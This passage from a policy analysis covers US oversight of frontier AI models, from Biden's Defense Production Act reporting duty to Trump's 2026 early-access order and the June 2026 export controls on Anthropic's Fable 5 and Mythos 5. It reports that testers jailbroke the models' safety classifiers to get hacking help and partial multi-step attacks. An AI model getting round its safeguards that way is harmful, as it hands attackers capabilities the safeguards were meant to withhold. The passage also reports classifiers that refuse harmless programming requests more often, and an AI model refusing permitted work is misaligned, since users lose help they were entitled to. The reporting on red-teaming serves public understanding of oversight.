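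Section 4.2 also set no passing score and gave nobody the power to block a model. If a developer had reported that its model gave novices good advice on growing a dangerous virus, officials could have asked the company to wait or looked for another law that let them act.

Later accounts sometimes blur this distinction. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), for example, says that Biden used the act to "require AI model testing", which overstates what companies had to do.

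### One survey and a proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Boak (2024) reported the new requirement three days later in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. The department announced it on social media but gave few details, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a mid-2024 legal analysis by the Institute for Law & AI.

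Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2024) explained that the bureau's existing rules required companies to report only after it sent them a survey. In September 2024 the bureau therefore proposed regular reporting for leading AI developers and cloud providers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024).

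The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), set out this procedure:

1. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it planned to train a model above the threshold, or acquire a large cluster, within six months. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October.
2. The bureau would send the company questions about training, the security of weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security.
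3. The company would have 30 days to answer. If the bureau found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to complete them, and it would have seven days to answer any requests for clarification.
4. A company with no further plans to report would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, after which it could stop.

Under the 2023 duty, officials would often have learned about a large training run before it started. But in pre-deployment testing, the government first sees a model when the developer chooses to share it, which may be shortly before release.

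The answers would have been confidential, because the act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The public would therefore have learned little from the reports, even about a model that had done badly in its tests.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Zero was possible because the threshold for models was higher than the computation used to train all or virtually all models then in use. The bureau expected the reports to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies had to report.

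The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. Another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), wanted the bureau to go further. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a way for companies' employees and outsiders to submit reports voluntarily. This would have helped with a weakness of the proposal, its reliance largely on what companies chose to write about themselves.

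The bureau had not put the rule into force when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and it had still not done so by 20 July 2026. The proposal would have added a section 702.7 to the federal regulations on industrial surveys. Those regulations still ended at section 702.6 on that date, according to eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition.

It is less certain whether the bureau ever formally withdrew the proposal. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, a page on an independent website, lists the proposal but no withdrawal notice, though a later notice could have had a different docket number. This makes no practical difference to developers, because a proposed rule is not binding.

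The Commerce Department kept its general power to survey companies. Surveys under the same section of the Defense Production Act are mandatory and take place "on occasion", according to a 2025 notice in the Federal Register. The department could survey AI developers again, but only while the act is in force.

Congress has to keep renewing most of the act, including this power. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, which monitors federal spending. In December Congress extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Any survey after that date would need a further extension. A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill to extend the act to 2031, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's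 *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

### Could the act support routine reporting?

Technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists attacked Biden's use of the act in January 2024, just before the first reports were due. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024), an excerpt from a Politico report, says they mainly objected to using emergency powers to make companies give up information. The administration answered that the national security threat from AI justified using them.

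Biden's order did not name a section of the act, but the bureau later relied on section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act. The section expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The government's case depended on showing that it could use this power without an emergency, that frontier models mattered to national defence, that safety tests were relevant, and that it could make companies report repeatedly.

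Some critics argued that the Defense Production Act was about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI considered both arguments legally dubious. Reporting a test result does not restrict what a company may build or sell, and the act covers defence needs in emergencies and "during peacetime", a phrase that appears in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief by Mehra (2025), one of Biden's critics.

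The bureau linked the reporting duty to national defence. It argued that manufacturers of aircraft, missile launchers and surveillance equipment already used AI and would need more capable models to remain competitive. In its view, the government therefore had to know which companies were developing such models and whether it should encourage more development.

Mehra replied that presidents had used the act for tangible needs, such as ventilators during the pandemic, but AI was not in short supply. She also argued that Biden's real concerns were issues such as discrimination and lost jobs. Neil Chilson, the AI policy specialist, made a similar objection at a House hearing in March 2024. He said the government would be able to monitor an entire industry for risks unrelated to production, according to The Washington Times (2024).

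The bureau has the better argument, because officials may need to study an industry to find out whether a shortage is coming. Section 4.2 itself refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, although Biden mentioned discrimination and jobs at the start of his order.

**The relevance of safety tests.** The reason for including a company's red-team results in a study of industrial capacity is less obvious. The bureau argued that the armed forces could not rely on models that behaved unpredictably or that an enemy could manipulate. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use AI to develop weapons.

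Mehra argued that a court would want a clear connection between the reports and the act's purposes, and a specific rather than speculative threat. The connection is easy to see for a model that the Pentagon might buy, but it depends more on the risk of misuse for a chatbot that no defence company would use. The act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, so a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon is relevant to it.

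Mehra herself thought courts would probably accept an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if its purpose was to guard against foreign adversaries. On her view, a president might have been able to keep part of section 4.2 by tying it more closely to foreign threats.

The critics' case is strongest on the demand for continuing reports with no end date. In a 2015 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described its surveys as a way to collect information on the health and competitiveness of industry. According to the Institute for Law & AI, these surveys had normally captured an industry's condition at one time, and the bureau had last assessed the AI industry in 1994. The institute quoted George H. W. Bush, who complained in 1992 that using section 705 to collect such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans".

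Still, the act allows the president to require companies to report and keep records, and it does not limit them to one report each. The bureau also had a practical reason to ask repeatedly, since a survey of AI companies soon goes out of date. The critics' case is stronger on how earlier presidents used the act than on its wording, which favours the government.

Mehra raised another possible obstacle, the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read a law as granting powers of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly did so. She thought the reports might be costly enough to trigger the doctrine and might slow American companies in their competition with China, but she had no figures for the cost. Her objection is unconvincing because the bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year, spread over some of the world's richest companies.

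The doctrine would be a more serious problem for compulsory testing. Ball and Frazier concluded in May 2026 that forcing a company to disclose a model to the government did not fit neatly into any of the act's powers. A court could therefore uphold a duty to report test results but reject a duty to disclose the model itself.

Nobody had challenged section 4.2 in court by mid-2024, and Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on it. Some critics wanted Congress to settle the matter instead, and the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called for lawmakers to consider reforms before renewing the Defense Production Act.

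In February 2026, a year after the revocation, Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that he might invoke the same act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms for using its AI. Anthropic did not want the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritize contracts. This would have been far more coercive than the reporting duty that Republicans had called "overreach". Rozenshtein added that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act did not cover AI at all.

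### What the government lost

Ending the duty in January 2025 probably had little immediate effect, because quarterly reporting had not begun and few models, if any, had been above the threshold when the bureau proposed it. But the bureau expected the duty to cover more companies over time, so it would have become more useful.

Once the duty ended, companies could refuse to report their test results to the government. Meta, for example, was not part of CAISI's May 2026 agreements, but under section 4.2 it would have had to report on any model above the threshold. Officials also lost a regular source of information about planned training runs, how companies protected model weights, and where large computing clusters were located.

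When a developer cooperates, officials can learn more from voluntary testing than they would have from the reports, because CAISI does not have to rely on the developer's account of its results. The first two testing agreements date from August 2024, when Biden's order was still in force, so they were not created to replace the duty, and for a few months the government could use both.

Trump's June 2026 order added early access as another voluntary channel but did not bring back mandatory reporting. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order also left out the administration's idea, raised about six months earlier, of exploring the need for a national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models.

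## Early government access under the June 2026 executive order

Trump requested early access mainly in response to one model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the model found thousands of flaws, unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave it to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they used it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

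### From Mythos Preview to a signed order

Project Glasswing put a private company, Anthropic, in charge of deciding which organisations could repair their systems first. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organisations, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Officials cited national security and questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The concern about computing power suggests that they also wanted to protect the government's own use of the model.

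Around the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings about the dangers of such models, one with technology and security companies and the other with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was discussing a plan to make the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Officials also briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order. An early, unsigned draft would have made review of new models mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware.

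Officials were worried about both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with similar skills that OpenAI had announced. Teresa Carlson, who runs Anthropic's business with governments, later called the "Mythos moment" a "wake-up call". In FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*, she gave the industry much of the credit for urging the White House to look at the model.

According to Claims Journal (2026), White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, treasury secretary Scott Bessent and then national cyber director Sean Cairncross led work on the order. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed the signing because he was concerned about competition with China. The draft gave the government 90 days of access to a new model, while the version he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a law firm's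 analysis, describes the shorter period as the most significant change and a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

A 90-day review could have lasted about as long as the interval between versions of a model. Anthropic had Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, by June and launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. A shorter review, however, gives testers less time to find out what a model can do, and they had already run short of time with o1 in 2024.

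On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was expanding access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 200. A month earlier, the White House had opposed an expansion to 120.

### What section 3 offers developers

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the White House text, a developer that takes part can:

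1. ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the company's secrets and intellectual property and guard against hackers and disloyal insiders;
3. work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

The order does not set out what happens if officials find a serious problem during the 30 days. Section 3 gives them no power to delay the release. It also sets no minimum period, so a developer could offer a week of access.

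Other parts of the order explain what the trusted partners are for. Section 2 directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and prioritise repairs. Without it, 50 organisations using the same model might all report the same flaw to a software maker while nobody looked for others.

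A rural hospital may not have anyone who can use such a model safely. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* pointed out that the order does not address this problem. Carlson also acknowledged that some organisations were not ready for the models' full capabilities. A small hospital might benefit more if its software suppliers had early access and sent it the fixes.

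### When the 30 days begin

In the order, the 30 days come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many news reports, including Forlini (2026), *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead described them as a period before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also described the order as a request to see models before the public does.

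The difference matters when a developer releases a model in stages. Suppose it gives a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. Under the order, the government could have access from 30 January, 61 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, access would begin on 2 March, a day after the banks and hospitals received the model and too late for officials to test it first or help choose who received it.

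The word "other" also implies that the government is itself a trusted partner and gets the model first. The text does not cover a developer that skips the partners and releases a covered model to everyone at once. The unpublished framework may cover this case and may also count the days differently.

### The clause ruling out licensing

Trump's order provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. A licensing system would require a developer to get official permission before releasing a model, and preclearance would similarly require officials to approve each model in advance.

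The clause limits only section 3 of the order, although National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes it as applying to all of the order's provisions. The clause did not affect export-control law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic later the same month.

The clause is also hard for a company to enforce because, under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials treated early access as compulsory, a developer could cite the clause in public or in negotiations, but it would have to base any successful lawsuit on another law.

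### The unpublished framework

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wanted CAISI to run the evaluations instead because it had "sophisticated testing" and already worked closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also worried that the benchmark would leave companies unsure how much scrutiny to expect from the NSA.

A White House official told Axios that agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported that the companies had still not seen details of the framework on the morning of the official briefing. Both reports can be true if the companies saw only an early draft or part of the text.

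White House staff briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself.

That day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not intend to publish the framework. The order requires a classified benchmark but does not classify the framework. A White House official had already told Axios that the absence of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that officials still promised a public event in August to promote the framework. According to CBS News, the White House had not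 published the text as of 10 September. It still had not done so by mid-October, when Conner listed the questions the framework left open.

Outsiders' knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended the briefing. They told Axios that the government would keep models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Several officials from different parts of the administration would carry out the review, so no single agency would be in charge.

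They also said that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's staff. If she is right, the framework would restrict a company's use of its own unreleased model, which few other proposals have tried to do. But the word could also refer to government employees. The order calls for protection against insiders when the government has access, and limiting the number of officials who can use a model would be an obvious way to provide it.

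Reports also differ on whether the companies accepted the framework. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported a week later that the White House had announced no agreements. The companies may have agreed informally, but the later behaviour of OpenAI and Google is better evidence that they accepted it.

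### Models the government has reviewed

The government was reviewing models before the framework existed. Officials worked with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google announced on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its security model 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to Forlini. Semafor reported that the framework would probably follow the approach of these reviews.

The clearest case since August is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra and called the process "productive". He said it was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it." OpenAI released the model on 3 September, first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. It planned to offer it to paying customers within days but keep the most powerful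 hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. It gave the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts at first and said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reported that the early access was part of the government's voluntary process.

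The evidence for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is weaker. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relying on the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had let American organisations test the model before its release on 1 September. They may have tested it under Anthropic's older agreement with CAISI rather than the new framework. Carlson said only that Anthropic had worked "very closely with the White House" on releasing its models.

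None of these accounts shows that the NSA found any of the models to be a covered frontier model. They also do not show how long the reviews lasted, what the testers found or whether the developers changed anything as a result. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended the August briefing, but their attendance does not show that they have submitted a model under the framework.

### Does the framework need to be secret?

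There is a good reason to classify the benchmark. Hickok (2026) acknowledged in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a foreign government that saw the tests could work out which attacks American agencies can and cannot detect.

Hickok objects that the secrecy goes much further than this. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Even a developer's own staff may not learn how their model scored if they lack security clearances. Researchers outside the companies cannot tell whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently.

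The case for keeping the framework secret is much weaker. An attacker would learn very little about the tests from its rules on how long a review lasts, who may use the model and what happens after a bad result. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours stronger AI rules, argued that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish "baffling".

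Secrecy could also mean that the government reviews fewer models. Companies that officials did not brief may decide against a review because they don't know what it involves, according to people who spoke to Semafor. The administration has said it is talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which may help. But if the government published the unclassified rules, every developer could read them, including start-ups that officials have never heard of.

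The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* argues that, from what has leaked, the framework does not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. That fits the order's narrow focus on cyber capability, but the full framework could contain more than has leaked.

### The NSA sets the standard and applies it

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on science policy, criticised the NSA director's double role in setting the threshold for covered frontier models and deciding which models meet it. The federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and authority to catch a mistake. A dangerous model could reach the public without a review if the threshold were too high, and developers of fairly ordinary models might wait needlessly if it were too low.

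The director must consult other officials before deciding, but they all belong to the same administration, and only the NSA has the final decision.

The federation wants the Defense Department to bring in outside assessors from government-funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluations. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions. The extra check would take time and money, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

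This proposal would make the process more reliable, though perhaps less independent than the federation suggests. The centres do not depend on money from AI developers, so they have little reason to favour them. But they rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so a centre might hesitate to tell a major client that its benchmark was badly designed. Assessors who reported to another department, or to Congress, would be better placed to criticise the NSA.

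Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI because the public can see and question its work more easily. The NSA has a practical advantage, however, because it knows about attacks and software flaws that it cannot share with a civilian regulator. The two agencies could divide the work, with the NSA running the classified tests and the civilian agency publishing the rules and handling developers' complaints.

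### Choosing the trusted partners

The order gives no criteria for trusted partners beyond its aims of secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure. It does not make clear whether a foreign government could qualify. The companies already run their own early-access programmes, which show how they select participants without public federal rules.

| Developer | Programme | Models | First users | Source |
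|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Project Glasswing | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5.1 | About 50 organisations in April, with an expansion to 200 announced in June | Mondaq, ITPro |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Access | GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations | Axios |
| Google | Fairwind | Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted cybersecurity experts | BOL News |

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, health care providers and telecommunications services as examples of the defenders it is intended for. These are sensible choices, but a company deciding alone who gets access might favour its largest customers over a water utility that needs the model more.

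Government involvement could correct that bias but introduce a political one. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that it could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. His concern has some basis, since shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. A bank or software company that lost early access for political reasons would have more trouble proving it, because it could not point to a published rule that officials broke.

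The order tells officials to "collaborate" with developers on selection, so it does not give officials a veto. But in June, while agencies were still designing the framework, Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6, according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). He also said this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

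The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and CISA. A rule might admit companies that maintain widely used software or run a regional power grid, provided they can keep the model secure. The government could still keep the list of partners secret to avoid directing hackers to them. Published criteria would let a rejected applicant ask which condition it had failed to meet, though they would not prevent favouritism.

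It is also unsettled whether foreign governments will get early access. Anthropic reportedly did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, while OpenAI gave the institute access to Astra at about the same time. The difference suggests that developers decided for themselves whether to give allied governments access until later that month, when the White House reportedly asked both companies to let American officials test new models first.

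### Voluntary access as an expectation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted it would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. In their analysis published by Mondaq, the lawyers were more measured but also concluded that the order seems intended to achieve something close to mandatory approval through voluntary participation.

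Thierer is probably right that the new system is more arbitrary, because the framework reportedly leaves its main terms undefined, whereas Biden published his thresholds. Nobody outside the process can say whether it is more burdensome, because the government has not said how long its reviews take or what it asks companies to change. Developers can also legally refuse to take part, whereas Biden's reporting requirement was mandatory.

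Altman's "of course" suggests that OpenAI did not seriously consider refusing. He may simply think the reviews are useful, since he also told Axios that working closely with American and British testers would become more important as models improved. But the official policy of testing every new frontier model first makes participation sound expected rather than optional. No leading developer has publicly refused, so it is hard to know how the administration would respond if one did.

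Smaller developers may face pressure from customers instead. Some told Nolan they feared buyers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". The framework reportedly excludes open models, and companies that publish their models' weights do not know whether they could submit one.

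## When the government restricted releases: Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026

Trump's June order lets developers decide whether to give the government early access to a model. But officials can use other laws against a company, as they did ten days after Trump signed the order. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models unless the company first obtained export licences. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

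### Testing before the Fable 5 launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. Anything they flagged about hacking, biology or chemistry went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacked the cyber safeguards, and only vetted partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

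The safeguards mattered because the underlying model was unusually good at hacking. In a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working attack in 221 of 250 attempts (88 percent), compared with 9 percent for Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

The US government took part in testing Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, cited a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release. Any such approval must have been informal, and it did not stop other officials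 from objecting later.

It is unclear which American agency did the testing. In the system card's chapter on cyber risks, Anthropic named the British institute but no US agency. It also described an unnamed partner that tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single requests. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model when it assessed GLM-5.2, so it may have been that partner.

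The British testers had more success. Within a few hours they found a way to get answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes make an agent carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably complete a long one. They were still working when Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic published these results on launch day and warned that preventing every jailbreak was probably impossible, so officials already had reason to expect that someone would bypass the safeguards. The argument that followed was about how much harm one method could do.

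### Why the Commerce Department acted

Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the administration then told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, according to Fortune (2026).

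The two sides disagree about Anthropic's response. David Sacks said Amodei refused to do either, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of not taking the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

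Sources also told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic this release would be the first test case for Trump's new order. That would have been a strange test, because Anthropic launched the models only a week after Trump signed the order, and agencies had until August to design the framework for early access.

Officials said the bypass unlocked the underlying model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026). It reported that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, supported Anthropic in an open letter.

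Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the reported results gave attackers nothing new. The same method might still have produced something worse, which may be what worried officials. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI had tested both the original safeguards and an improved version and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the ban.

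Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. His account is hard to reconcile with CAISI's reported praise, unless CAISI found something before the ban that neither side has disclosed.

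The government may have had other reasons for the ban. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reported that officials acted after suspecting that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. This would explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, whose users didn't need to bypass safeguards because Anthropic had already removed them. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cited a Washington Post report that traced the dispute to Anthropic expanding access to Mythos Preview on 2 June.

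Anthropic warned that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow weakness in its safeguards, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. The administration had a narrower rule in mind. An official said that other models were less dangerous than Mythos, and that any model at least as dangerous would have to go through the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). That rule would let most releases continue, but it is very close to compulsory preclearance, which the June order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorise.

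### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again without a licence. His letter giving permission, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), covered organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

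The government first restored access to the version with fewer safeguards, for users it had approved, while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable to the public. This makes sense if the main aim was to control who could use the model.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of the risk of the models falling into the wrong hands.

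His letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by a law firm:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

The Commerce Department kept the right to consider reimposing the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane pointed out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and did not promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal. The commitments are also so general that the two sides could easily disagree about whether Anthropic had broken one.

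Anthropic gave more detail in its own post. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and help from its staff. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks, provide computing power for government research and share its reports on misuse before publishing them. Some of this continued work that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years.

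Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. With this classifier, Fable 5 would refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. The ban therefore led to stricter safeguards, but if Anthropic was right about the original finding, ordinary programmers lost some useful help for a very small gain in security.

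Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed rating each jailbreak by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. As Anthropic describes it, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two measures. An agreed scale would have helped in June, when officials had no published standard for deciding whether a jailbreak justified withdrawing a model.

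### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos 5 became partly available again, OpenAI agreed to restrict its own release of GPT-5.6. It had shown the model's capabilities to officials in advance. At the government's request, it released the model first to "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government, according to a statement quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

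OpenAI publicly called this a "short-term step" and the best way to make the model widely available within weeks. It said it would work with the administration on a process that officials could repeat for future models. Altman had been more critical of customer-by-customer approval when he spoke to his staff. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
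|---|---|---|
| Models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| Government action | Licence requirement | Request |
| Timing | Three days after Fable 5's public release | Before general release |
| Access during the restriction | None until 26 June, then Mythos 5 for approved organisations | Selected partners |
| General availability | Fable 5 on 1 July | 9 July |
| Penalty for refusal | Criminal and civil penalties | None reported |

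The request was voluntary in the sense that OpenAI had not received a letter like Anthropic's. But by the time OpenAI agreed, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks, and the government had shown that it could do the same to another company. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* described the restriction on GPT-5.6 as the government's decision.

Lutnick wanted to be sure that "all relevant parts of the government have tested and approved the model", according to an Axios report quoted in the Longer Ramblings blog post *Fables*. *Fables* suggests that if officials from several agencies had to examine each powerful model before its release, more of them might realise how quickly AI was advancing, and policy might improve. That is plausible, but officials could learn the same things by testing a model without also deciding which customers may buy it.

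Kessler confirmed in July that the government might use its legal powers against companies that stayed outside the voluntary system. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman from California, asked him what authority the government had to make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June order.

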